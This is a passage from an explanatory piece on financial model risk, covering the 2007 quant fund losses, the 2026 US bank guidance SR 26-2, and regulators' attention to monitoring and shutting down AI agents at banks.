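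In August 2007, the funds knew their models were failing, and a loss of 25 standard deviations would set off the cumulative-sum test on the first day. The problem was that most funds could respond only by selling, and automating the sales would have made the losses come faster. An automatic alarm is safest when it triggers an action that, unlike selling, stays harmless if many firms take it at once.

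### Periodic validation at banks

Banks check their models on a much slower schedule. From 2011, US banks followed guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it and withdrew several related documents, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve numbers the new guidance SR 26-2 and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

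Under SR 26-2, validation generally takes place before a bank first uses a model. Reviewers examine the model's assumptions and compare its outputs with real outcomes. Banks then monitor whether the model still performs as expected. The guidance sets no fixed interval for this monitoring, so the frequency depends on the model, its importance and the data available. A bank that reviews residuals (the differences between outputs and outcomes) monthly could miss a failure that starts and ends between two reviews.

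Validation can find errors that live monitoring cannot. Before October 1987, a reviewer could have asked who would buy if all the portfolio insurers sold at once. Monitoring the models' residuals would not have revealed this problem until the insurers were all selling. SR 26-2 encourages this kind of question by telling banks to consider assumptions and data that several of their models share. But it addresses each bank separately, and a single bank can't see which of its assumptions its competitors also use.

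The guidance is also voluntary. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

The OCC (2026) issued a framework for its bank examiners that covers the generative and agentic AI left out of SR 26-2. Under the framework, risk depends on what a system can do, not on how advanced it is, so a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework is dated 4 November and covers monitoring as well as procedures for suspending systems or reversing harmful actions, but adds no new requirements.

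Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (October 2026) reported that US agencies were questioning banks about how they monitor AI agents and shut them down. Many banks may not have good answers, since a Wolters Kluwer survey cited by Wang and Saxena found that 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.
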